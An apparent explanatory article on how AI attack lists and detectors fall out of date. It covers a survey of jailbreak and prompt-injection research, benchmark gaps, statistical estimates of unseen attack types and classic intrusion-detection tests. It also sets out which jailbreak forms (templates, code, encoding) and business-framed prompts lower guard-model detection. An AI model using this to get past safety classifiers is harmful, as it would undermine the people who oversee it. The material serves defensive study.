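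Many mentions referred to the same attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that searches for text strings that jailbreak a model, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. After merging such names, partly by hand, the researchers had 2,521 distinct groups of attacks, which they sorted into a taxonomy of 507 narrow categories, 316 of them for jailbreaking.

Only 401 of the categories contained an attack from the papers. The researchers wrote the other 106 from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do. One, for example, covers instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. A list with such categories can include an attack before any paper describes it, if the maintainers guess correctly.

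To judge novelty, Gemini checked whether a paper presented an attack as its own contribution or took it from earlier work. Iyer and colleagues then looked for suspicious cases, such as two papers claiming the same attack, reviewed 76 by hand and corrected 33. Their novelty rate is the number of claims to a new attack divided by all mentions of attacks:

| Period | Papers | Mentions | Claims to a new attack | Novelty rate | Claims per paper |
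|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 |
| Late 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| Early 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

Iyer and colleagues describe a peak of 26.9% in late 2023, followed by stability at around 18%. The earlier figure of 52.4% comes from only three papers, so ignoring it is reasonable. But the rate has risen in every period since late 2024, so "stability" is a loose description. The last period has more claims than any other, even though it is incomplete because collection ended on 10 April 2026.

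The 18% depends partly on how many older attacks each paper mentions, so it doesn't measure the share of newly reported attacks that extend the taxonomy, as Iyer and colleagues interpret it. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with four older ones has a novelty rate of 20%, but comparing the same attack with nine older ones would lower the rate to 10%, though the paper would contribute just as much. Some of the fall in the rate between late 2023 and late 2024 happened because the average number of attacks mentioned per paper rose from six to eight. The number of new attacks claimed per paper has changed much less, so the total number of new attacks has grown roughly in line with the number of papers.

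An attack can be new without needing a new category, and the study suggests that only a very small share of attacks need one. That share is closer to the proportion Gemini could not place. Gemini could answer that no category fitted, and 161 of the 2,521 groups (6.4%) ended up without one. Only 41 of those had been claimed as new. On review, most were vague umbrella terms, attacks outside the study's scope, or not attacks at all. About eight were borderline, and the researchers concluded that none was a new type missing from their taxonomy.

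That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers used the same papers to help build the taxonomy. A fairer test would be to freeze the categories as of the end of 2024 and try to sort the attacks published afterwards into them. The researchers have released their records with the period of each attack, so someone could approximate this test by counting how many categories received their first attack in each half-year.

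### What a language model misses when it sorts

Gemini assigned 95.2% of the groups to categories, and simple name matching assigned the rest. Experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's assignments and accepted 92%, but that figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. Two experts who each checked the same 115 cases agreed on the exact category in only 70.4% of them. When they disagreed, it was usually because one accepted Gemini's category and the other wanted a narrower one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same category as Gemini for 63% of the 200.

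A more serious problem for measuring staleness is that Gemini missed unfamiliar attacks. An expert found 85 attacks in 13 of the papers, and Gemini had extracted 76 of them. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, even though some papers described them in as much detail as famous attacks in the same paragraph. Iyer and colleagues suggest that Gemini recognises an attack more reliably if the attack's name appeared often in its training data. If so, a language model is least reliable on the attacks that would show that a list is out of date. They point out that a paper usually describes its own new attack prominently, which should reduce the problem, but 13 papers are too few to tell by how much.

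Gemini also named the wrong source in 14 of 100 attributions checked. Many of these errors credited an academic paper with an attack that had started elsewhere. Prompt injection first became public through Goodside's posts and Willison's blog, so anyone who searched only academic papers could date it too late and miscalculate the lag.

### Sixty overfull categories

The taxonomy has no category called "other", but 60 of its categories each contain at least ten distinct techniques. The largest, for images altered to mislead a model, contains 126 techniques. Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting it by method, for example into attacks that place a conspicuous patch on the image and attacks that use written text within it.

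These 60 categories contain at least 901 of the 2,360 categorized groups, or 38%. The researchers give exact counts for six of the categories, which total 361 groups, and the other 54 must contain at least 540 between them.

Overfull categories are easy to overlook because every case in them has a specific-sounding label, but they do not always mean the list is stale. If the same defence works against all 126 image attacks, a team may have no reason to separate them. The threshold of ten is also arbitrary. Categories fill up as researchers collect more papers, so comparisons over time should use the same number of cases from each period.

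### Benchmarks as old lists

A list can be current while the tests people run are still based on an older idea of the threats. Iyer and colleagues used their taxonomy to check how much the public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests, cover. They arranged the categories in a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's goals: getting harmful output, hijacking a system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting a service. The six columns are the defences an attack gets around, such as input filters or the boundary between trusted and outside text.

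HarmBench tests jailbreaks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test prompt injection against agents. Together the three cover at most six cells, or 25%. Adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which also test jailbreaks, covers no further cells. Coverage rises to about 80% when cells are weighted by the number of attack categories they contain, because the benchmarks test the areas that researchers have studied most. A developer who wants to resist well-known attacks might prefer the 80% figure, but the 25% figure is more useful for finding whole kinds of attack that nobody tests.

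None of the six benchmarks covers service disruption. In one published attack, OverThink, reasoning models produced up to 46 times as many tokens as normal while still giving correct answers. A benchmark that grades only the answers would miss the attack, just as the travel company's guard model would pass every request in the fare-search attack. A benchmark would have to record tokens, time or cost to detect OverThink.

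Some details of the audit are questionable. Iyer and colleagues report that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but in their own table InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two. One of those cells, stealing information through indirect injection, has no categories in the taxonomy, although both benchmarks test it and EchoLeak worked that way. The researchers attribute the empty cell to gaps in their collection of papers. It may also result from their sorting rules, which gave each category a single cell and put 45 of the 49 indirect injection categories under hijacking. An empty cell can therefore result from how the categories were sorted, and someone should check for that before reporting a missing attack.

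### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

A team can also use its own cases to estimate how often it will meet something new. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next case will be of a type the team has not seen:

types seen exactly once ÷ all cases

To see why this works, suppose that a type makes up a share p of all attacks and that n cases arrive independently. The chance of seeing that type exactly once is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because any one of the n cases could be that type and the other n − 1 must all be other types. Summing this over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, and dividing by n leaves the sum of p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

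That sum is also the chance that a new case belongs to a type absent from the previous n − 1 cases. For each type, p is the probability that the new case is of that type, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that none of the earlier cases were. With a few hundred cases, the chance after n cases is almost the same.

Suppose a company recorded 200 attacks last year. Six types occurred 110, 50, 20, 8, 4 and 2 times, and six more occurred once each. Dividing the six types that occurred once by the 200 attacks gives an estimate of 3%, so about three of the next hundred attacks should belong to types the company has never seen. Because the estimate is based on only six single cases, the true figure could easily be 1% or 5%.

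The company can make this calculation only if analysts recorded what was different about the six single cases. If the analysts had filed all six as prompt injection, no type would have occurred exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. Filing them under "other" would also give zero, because "other" would count as one type with six cases. A team that uses a closed list can therefore estimate that it will never meet a new type of attack because its analysts had no way to record one.

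The estimate also assumes that future attacks come from the same mix as past ones. Attackers who read the company's list can choose something that isn't on it. If a fifth of next year's attackers switch to types the company has never seen, and the rest behave as before, the share of attacks that are of unseen types will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%. The estimate from last year's records would still be 3%. The formula also treats each case as independent, but attackers copy each other, so one successful new attack may produce fifty cases in a week.

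Unlike a company's routine cases, which have the opposite bias, academic papers overrepresent new attacks because researchers usually need something new to publish. A high rate of new attacks in papers does not mean that ordinary companies face new attacks at the same rate.

### Broad lists and detailed lists

All these measures depend on how finely the maintainers divide the list. If the company in the example separated its 110 prompt injections by wording, and 50 wordings occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate would rise from 3% to 28% without any change in the attacks. A list with the single category "attack on an AI system" would never need another entry, but it would be useless.

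Changes between versions are difficult to compare across lists because some lists are more detailed than others. OWASP kept all ten of its categories in the 2026 revision. ATLAS, which is much more detailed, had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques in October 2021, according to MITRE (2021). By September 2025 MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, or 112 in total. By May 2026 the total was about 170, an increase of roughly half in eight months. OWASP could absorb many of the same developments by widening its descriptions.

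Detail alone doesn't explain the growth. MITRE ATT&CK is more detailed than ATLAS, but it grew only 1.3% in the six months to October 2026, adding nine entries to the 697 techniques and sub-techniques in its April release. ATT&CK is an older catalogue of more familiar attacks, while developers are still changing what AI agents can do. OWASP's LLM list also changed quickly when it was new. OWASP (2023) reported with version 0.5 that the team had replaced half the entries in its first draft in the five weeks after announcing the project.

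The entries in a list can also change while the total stays the same. ATLAS had 16 tactics in October 2021 and has 16 now, but MITRE (2026) dates 14 of the current ones after October 2021, so it must have removed or recreated most of the original set. A comparison should therefore match individual entries as well as count them.

Counting edited entries, on the other hand, can overstate how much a list has changed. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that CWE 5.0, released in October 2026, made "major changes" to 1,179 of its 1,477 entries but added only 16 weaknesses. The release introduced a new data format, which probably accounts for most of the edits. The version that introduced prompt injection raised the number of weaknesses only from 939 to 940, according to MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.15 and Version 4.16*. A list that never changes may be complete or abandoned. The Common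 Malware Enumeration, for example, has not changed since its last entry in January 2007.

People and models apply broad categories more consistently than narrow ones. In the study by Iyer and colleagues, Gemini and Claude agreed on 94.5% of cases when choosing among the four targets, 80.5% among the 24 cells, and 63% among the 507 categories. A team that records both a broad category and a short description of each attack can compare its counts from year to year and reread the descriptions when it suspects that a category is missing.

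## What does a classifier trained on known attacks do with an unknown one?

In the study by Iyer and colleagues, Gemini could answer that no category fitted an attack, but many classifiers in security software don't have that option. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class, and developers usually train it on examples labelled by people. If the labels come from a fixed list of attacks, the classifier has the same gaps as the list. It may also have others, since the training data may not include examples of every type of attack on the list.

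### From a list to training labels

Suppose the travel company wants software to sort the attacks on its agent. Its developers choose three classes: prompt injection, jailbreak and data leakage. They collect a few thousand past attacks and ask annotators to label each one. If an attack fits none of the classes, the annotator either gives it the nearest label or leaves it out. Either way, no example in the training data is labeled "none of these".

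The developers turn each label into three numbers, such as (1, 0, 0) for prompt injection and (0, 1, 0) for jailbreak. For each example, the classifier calculates a score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The error is 0.69 if p is 50% and 0.05 if p is 95%. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the average error, which favours giving one of the three classes a high probability on every example.

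The usual conversion from scores to probabilities is called softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

probability of class i = e^(score i) ÷ sum of e^(score j) over all classes j

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so it can't return (0, 0, 0), which would be the right answer for an attack outside all three classes.

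### A confident label for the wrong attack

Real classifiers use thousands of measurements, but one is enough to show the problem. Suppose a classifier counts the commands in a message. Each command adds 1 point to the score for prompt injection, 0.25 to the score for jailbreak, and nothing to the score for data leakage. The fare-search request that ran up the company's bill has four commands: find the cheapest fare, check every date, include nearby airports, and recheck each result.

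| Class | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 54.60 | 93.6% |
| Jailbreak | 1 | 2.72 | 4.7% |
| Data leakage | 0 | 1.00 | 1.7% |

The 93.6% means that prompt injection is the best match of the three classes, not that the request has a 93.6% chance of being a prompt injection. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if all three were ten points lower, at −6, −9 and −10, the probabilities would be the same. A request that matches every class poorly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that matches prompt injection well.

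An input that is less like the training examples can get a more confident label. With eight commands, the scores would be 8, 2 and 0, and the probability of prompt injection would rise to 99.7%, even if no attack in the training data had more than six commands.

A company might try to catch unfamiliar attacks by having an analyst check every label with a probability below 90%. The analyst would see neither version of the fare search. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of research on this problem, states that "uncertain is not unknown". An ordinary attack that combines prompt injection and jailbreaking may get an uncertain label, while a completely new one gets a confident label.

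Developers can instead have the classifier calculate a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. With the standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), the scores of −6, −9 and −10 would all give probabilities below 1%. An input that matches every class poorly would therefore no longer get a high probability for any of them. But the classifier would still give the original fare search, with a score of 4, a 98% probability of being a prompt injection.

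### When the choices are "attack" and "benign"

Many detectors have only two classes, attack and benign. These detectors are more likely to miss an unfamiliar attack than to give it the wrong name.

Suppose a detector starts with a score of −3, because most messages are harmless, and adds 2 for each sign of a known attack, such as a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. A message with two signs scores 1, which gives a 73% probability of an attack. A message with none stays at −3, which gives 4.7%. The fare search has none of the signs, so the detector passes it as benign. The request gets a low score only because it lacks known signs, which is a reasonable basis for judging nearly every message harmless except a new attack.

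A detector can still flag an unfamiliar attack that shares signs with known ones. In that case, the two-class detector may be more useful than the three-class one, because it warns the company without naming the wrong type of attack.

### Open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, a system is allowed to label an input as belonging to none of its known classes. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formalized the problem for computer vision. In its example, a classifier trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds gets a picture of a raccoon. A linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier, draws a flat boundary between the classes and labels everything on one side "dog", including the raccoon if it falls there, however far it is from any dog in the training data.

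They measure how open a task is with a formula:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are those the system has to identify. Suppose the travel company trains a classifier on the four categories in its list and wants it to identify the same four. If attackers use only those types, openness is 1 − √(8 ÷ 8), or 0%. If they use sixteen types, including the four, openness is 1 − √(8 ÷ 20), or about 37%. The formula is useful for comparing experiments, but a security team can't calculate its own openness because it doesn't know how many types attackers will use.

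Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training examples "open space", where a classifier has no good basis for any label. Open space risk is the share of the region with a given label that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx ÷ ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the label and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space with that label, and S is a large ball that contains O and the training examples of the class. The ball keeps the quantities finite.

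With one measurement, the integrals are lengths. Suppose the prompt injections in the training data have between 2 and 6 commands and a message can have up to 50. A rule that labels everything from 2 upwards covers a length of 48, of which 44 is beyond the examples, so the open space risk is 44 ÷ 48, or 92%. Adding an upper limit of 8 commands reduces the covered length to 6 and the open part to 2, for a risk of 33%. The 1-vs-set machine, proposed by Scheirer and colleagues, similarly adds a second boundary on the far side of the class.

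An upper limit of 6 would reduce the risk to zero, but the system would then reject a genuine prompt injection with seven commands. The method therefore minimises a weighted sum of open space risk and errors on the training data.

The fare search, with its four commands, counts as a prompt injection under all these limits. Open space risk restricts labels only far from the known examples, and how far away an attack is depends on what the developers measure. If they also counted paid searches per request, the fare search would be far from every earlier attack.

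### The DARPA tests of 1998 and 1999

MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran the largest early tests of detectors on unfamiliar attacks, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe the 1998 test, for which they built a network that imitated a small Air Force base, with software simulating hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with labelled attacks, then had to find 120 attacks, some of types that had not appeared before, in two weeks of unlabelled traffic.

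At 10 false alarms a day, the top two systems in each category detected an average of 63% to 93% of the attacks that had appeared in the training data. The detection rate for new attacks was below 25% in two categories, denial of service and "remote-to-local" attacks (in which an outsider gains access to a machine).

New attacks were about as easy to detect as old ones in the other two categories: probes, which scan a network for weak points, and "user-to-root" attacks, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers. The new probes used the same network services as the old ones, and many of the new user-to-root attacks still ended with the attacker opening an administrator's command line, which left similar traces. Detection therefore depended more on an attack's resemblance to the training examples than on whether it was new.

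The three best general-purpose systems labelled all the traffic from nine new attacks as normal. Some of these attacks were conspicuous, including one that sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within a few seconds. Small changes could also hide an old attack. Most systems missed a variant of an illegal file download attack that just used smaller files.

Lincoln Laboratory designed its 1999 test mainly to measure how well systems detect new attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports on 18 systems and more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The best system in each category detected 72% of old attacks on average but only 19% of new ones. All 18 systems missed the same ten types entirely.

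The scoring required a system to give only the time of the attack and the victim's address, so a system lost nothing by not knowing the attack's name. The scoring also didn't penalize a system for missing attacks that its developers had not designed it to detect. The 19% therefore measures a failure to notice the attacks at all.

Better classification would not have fixed some of these misses. Many systems missed an attack on ARP, a protocol that computers use to find one another on a local network, because they did not monitor that protocol or did not analyse it closely enough. Lippmann and colleagues suggest an easy check that a team can do before any experiment, which is to find out where a new attack leaves traces and whether the detector reads them. The check would have exposed the problem at the travel company, whose guard model reads messages but not bills.

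These tests are old, and many of the systems used rules that experts had written by hand. The traffic was also artificial and fairly light, so the false alarm rates may not apply elsewhere. But hand-written and learned rules had the same weakness in 1998, so it is hard to attribute the weakness to one technique.

### The KDD contest

The 1999 KDD Cup, a machine learning contest, used data from the DARPA tests. Its task description, hosted on OpenML, lists 24 attack types in the training data and 14 more that appear only in the test data. According to the description, some experts believed that most new attacks are variants of known ones, so the signatures of known attacks might be enough to catch them.

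*Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) reports the results of the winning entry, which had to classify each connection as normal or as one of four kinds of attack.

| Actual class | Connections | Called normal | Called another kind of attack | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe | 4,166 | 511 | 184 | 83.3% |
| Denial of service | 229,853 | 5,299 | 1,328 | 97.1% |
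| User-to-root | 228 | 168 | 30 | 13.2% |
| Remote-to-local | 16,189 | 14,527 | 302 | 8.4% |

The winner classified almost 93% of all connections correctly, mostly because denial-of-service attacks were common and easy to classify. When it misclassified an attack, it labelled the attack normal 92% of the time. The organisers had tried to discourage this by setting a 4-point penalty for labelling a remote-to-local attack normal, the largest for any mistake.

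One of the simpler entries helps explain the result. It gave each connection the label of the most similar connection in the training data, and it did better than most of its competitors. But a list of attack classes doesn't help when a new attack looks more like legitimate use than like anything on the list. The entry labeled 15,785 of the remote-to-local attacks (97.5%) as normal because the most similar training example was ordinary traffic.

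Elkan's figures combine old and new attack types, so they don't show how much of this was due to the new ones. Remote-to-local attacks also made up only 0.23% of connections in training, compared with 5.2% in the test, so even the familiar types had few training examples.

Laskov, Düssel and colleagues (2005) separated the two effects in *Learning intrusion detection*. They used the contest's data to build one test with familiar attack types and another with unfamiliar ones, keeping the share of attacks at 5% in both. They compared seven supervised methods, which learn from labelled attacks, with four unsupervised ones, which look for connections unlike the rest.

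The supervised methods were clearly better than the unsupervised ones on familiar attacks. The best, a decision tree, detected 95% of those attacks while raising false alarms on 1% of normal connections. All seven supervised methods did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. The unsupervised methods did about equally well on both tests, since every attack was unfamiliar to them. But on the unfamiliar attacks they were only about as good as the supervised methods.

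Laskov and colleagues recommend unsupervised methods where a company expects unknown attacks, because these methods don't require labelling. That advantage is limited, since the researchers used labelled attacks to choose the settings of the unsupervised methods too. The results give a company little reason to replace a classifier with an anomaly detector, but they don't show whether the two would catch different attacks if it ran both.

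Newer classifiers have the same problem. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) tested two kinds of neural network on CICIDS2017, a widely used collection of network traffic. Both were almost perfectly accurate on familiar attacks but missed far more of the new ones. An unsupervised method that looks for isolated points detected many of the unknown attacks but raised more false alarms. A method that draws a boundary around normal traffic best balanced detection against false alarms.

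### How random splits inflate results

Many published tests don't hold back any attack types, so their results can greatly overstate how well a detector works in use. Researchers often shuffle their data and split it into training and test sets. In ten-fold cross-validation, they repeat this ten times so that each example is in the test set once. If a malware family has fifty members in the data, some will almost certainly be in the training set, so the classifier is tested only on close relatives of examples it has already seen. In use, it would also encounter families that appeared after its training.

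Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested two well-known classifiers. Drebin looks at features of an app's code, and MaMaDroid looks at which functions call which others. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps it flags. A perfect score is 1.

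| How the researchers divided the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches how a company would use the classifier. In the third row, a classifier can do well by recognising an app's age. For example, if all the malicious apps in the data are older than a certain Android feature, any app in the data that uses the feature must be benign.

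The proportion of malware can also inflate results. With 90% malware in both training and testing, the correct time order still gave scores of 0.94 and 0.96, but a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on the same test. With 10% malware, the same program would score only 0.18.

TESSERACT does not isolate the effect of new malware families, because harmless apps also changed between 2014 and 2016. The test may also be too easy, because the researchers left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 13% of the collection they sampled from. Some of these doubtful cases may have been malware that most antivirus companies had not yet learned to detect.

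Developers can retrain a classifier on recent examples, but only after someone has found and labeled them. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

### Letting a classifier abstain

Developers can also let a classifier withhold its answer. The simplest way is to add a class called "other" and fill it with miscellaneous training examples. *Learning and the Unknown* argues that this is not enough for unknown inputs. The classifier learns to recognise the particular examples its developers put in "other", and the next new attack may look like none of them.

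A better approach is to check whether an input resembles the past members of its class. In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) apply this to malware by comparing the samples a classifier receives in use with its training data. They aim to detect that a classifier is becoming outdated before it makes many mistakes, and tested the method on Android and Windows malware. The underlying framework, which Jordaney (2019) calls Conformal Evaluator in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, assesses the decisions of an existing classifier, so a company doesn't have to replace it.

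In a simple version of the method, the travel company sets aside 99 known prompt injections and measures how far each one is from the nearest examples in the training data. It does the same for a new message that the classifier has labelled a prompt injection. If only one of the 99 is at least as far away as the new message, the message's p-value is

(1 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 2%

The 1s count the new message itself. If the company sets a 5% threshold, the system withholds the label and sends the message to an analyst. The company can calculate a p-value for each class in the same way, and these do not have to add up to 100%. A message could have p-values of 2%, 1% and 1%, which would make it unusual for every class, even though softmax gives it a 93.6% probability of being a prompt injection.

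The threshold also determines how many ordinary cases the system rejects. If future prompt injections come from the same mix as the 99, a threshold of 5% will reject about 5% of them. At a company with 2,000 prompt injections a day, an analyst would have to read about 100 that the classifier had labelled correctly. The mathematics guarantees only this rate, and gives no minimum for the share of unknown attacks the system will reject, because an unknown attack can be close to the known examples on the developers' chosen measure of distance.

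Checking every input against the training data can also take a lot of computing power. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) introduces versions that need less computation and match or improve on the original's results.

Letting a classifier abstain is useful only if someone examines the cases it rejects. Otherwise, "unknown" becomes another residual category, which the classifier fills automatically.

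### Sommer and Paxson on anomaly detection

Anomaly detection can in principle detect an attack that nobody has named, because it doesn't rely on attack classes. Developers build a model from a period of normal activity, and the detector raises an alert when something differs from that model by more than a set amount.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies seldom used anomaly detection on their networks, even though researchers had studied it for years and machine learning was succeeding in other fields. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to past examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary email, but an anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal activity, and its developers have to assume that those examples cover everything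 normal.

That assumption often fails on a network. Traffic varies greatly from hour to hour, and a new product or a holiday sale can look stranger than an attack. Mistakes also matter more than they do in a shop's book recommendations. A customer can ignore a bad recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between what the detector reports, which is that an event is unusual, and what the analyst needs to know, which is whether it is harmful.

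They still saw a use for machine learning in security, but advised researchers to choose a narrow task, understand what the detector was responding to, and test it on realistic traffic. One system in the 1998 DARPA test fits that advice. It learned the normal sequences of operations in particular programs on one type of computer, and detected all 22 user-to-root attacks on that type of computer with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day. Two systems with hand-written rules detected 77% and 91% of the same attacks, but with less than one false alarm a day.

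An anomaly detector can also learn to treat an attack as normal if the attacker is already active during its training period. A patient attacker can imitate normal activity too. In one of the attacks the best systems missed in 1998, a program on the victim's machine contacted the attacker once a day through what looked like ordinary web browsing.

### Ten attacks in a million requests

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the travel company's agent receives a million requests a day, ten of which are attacks. An anomaly detector catches all ten and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests. The number of false alarms is

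999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The company gets about 10,010 alerts a day, and only one in 1,001 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes about 834 hours, or the full working day of more than 100 people.

People who hear that a detector is "99% accurate" often assume that an alert is 99% likely to be an attack. The Swedish researcher Stefan Axelsson applied the name of this mistake, the base-rate fallacy, to intrusion detection around 2000. The correct probability comes from Bayes' theorem:

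P(attack | alert) = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that raise a false alarm. With b = 0.00001, d = 1 and f = 0.01, only 0.1% of alerts are real attacks. Better detection can't raise that percentage, because d is already at its maximum. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to reduce f to about 0.001%, or one false alarm for every 100,000 harmless requests.

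The same arithmetic makes some research results look worse. The DARPA network in 1998 had about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so the standard of 10 false alarms a day meant a false alarm rate of about 0.015%. The decision tree that Laskov and colleagues tested had a rate of 1%, which would have produced 660 false alarms a day on that network. Lippmann and colleagues considered a system almost unusable once false alarms passed the hundreds per day. The decision tree's result looks good partly because one in twenty connections in the test was an attack.

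A company could reduce the load by running a second check on the alerts. If the second check also had a false alarm rate of 1% and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 100 false alarms a day would remain. But two detectors that use similar measurements tend to make the same mistakes, because a request that is odd by one measure is often odd by the other. The second check could also discard the attack the first found, particularly if it is a classifier trained on known types.

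Unlisted attacks are rarer still. If there are ten attacks per million requests and 3% are of types the company has never seen, as in the Good–Turing example, one unlisted attack would occur about every 3.3 million requests. The anomaly detector would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each one. Even the correct alert would show the analyst an ordinary customer request for cheap flights.

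## How well do LLM guard models detect attacks they were not trained on?

Guard models usually start as language models trained on a huge amount of text, which gives them an advantage over the classifiers in the DARPA and KDD tests. A guard model may recognise a request for help with arson, for example, even if its safety training didn't cover arson. How often this works depends on whether the harm itself is missing from the guard's list or the request just takes an unfamiliar form.

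### Llama Guard's numbered list

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) introduced Meta's first guard model, with a list of six hazards: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's red team, which tests models by attacking them, used this list to label 13,997 prompts and their responses.

Criminal planning was a residual category for crimes such as arson, kidnapping and theft that fitted no other category. It was also the largest, with 3,915 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts (58%), compared with 89 for self-harm. The guard detected these prompts about as well as those in the best-detected named category. A residual category is less of a problem for a guard than for incident records, because a guard can block a request without knowing which crime it involves.

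The list now has fourteen hazards, numbered S1 to S14. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists them as violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice), privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse. The first thirteen follow a taxonomy from the industry group MLCommons, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. Meta added the fourteenth for models that can run code, and collected new training examples for the new categories.

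Each time an application calls Llama Guard, it sends a prompt containing an instruction, the numbered list of hazards, the conversation to check, and the required answer format. The answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", with the codes of any hazards listed after "unsafe". Developers can edit the list in the prompt without retraining the model.

To make that editing work, Inan and colleagues trained the guard to ignore harms that the list in the prompt leaves out. For some training examples, they deleted every category that the text violated and changed the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard couldn't memorise them. The guard should therefore label a request for help with a burglary "unsafe" only if the prompt includes criminal planning. This helps a company that has a good reason to allow something on the standard list, but it also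 makes "safe" the intended answer for any unlisted harm.

### Unlisted harms and unfamiliar requests

Llama Guard's fourteen categories all describe harmful content or abuse. None covers jailbreak techniques, so Llama Guard can detect a jailbreak only by recognising the harmful request inside it.

The attack on the travel company's fare search causes a harm that isn't on Llama Guard's list. The closest category is code interpreter abuse, which includes denial of service, but the attacker only asks for cheap flights. A "safe" label would be consistent with Llama Guard's training, and better training on the existing list wouldn't change that. If someone hides a request for burglary advice inside a story, however, "safe" would be a mistake, because the harm is listed and only the form is unfamiliar.

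*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how the form of a harmful request affects detection. Llama Guard detected 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. The researchers then rewrote each prompt with three known jailbreak methods, without changing what it asked for. Detection fell to 50% when a template surrounded the request, 20% when the request was written as computer code, and 12% when it was encoded. Some of the 28% that Llama Guard missed in plain language may have been harms missing from Llama Guard's list, since the prompts came from a dataset with its own list of hazards. But the further drop must come from the form, because the requests were the same.

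### The test with 145 new prompts

A larger comparison, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025), tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a business or research setting.

The table gives results for nine of the models. The first three columns of figures give Young's accuracy figures, the share of all prompts that each model judged correctly. The last two are estimates, calculated from Young's other figures, of the share of harmful prompts that each model detected.

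| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Drop (points) | Attacks detected, public | Attacks detected, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
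| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

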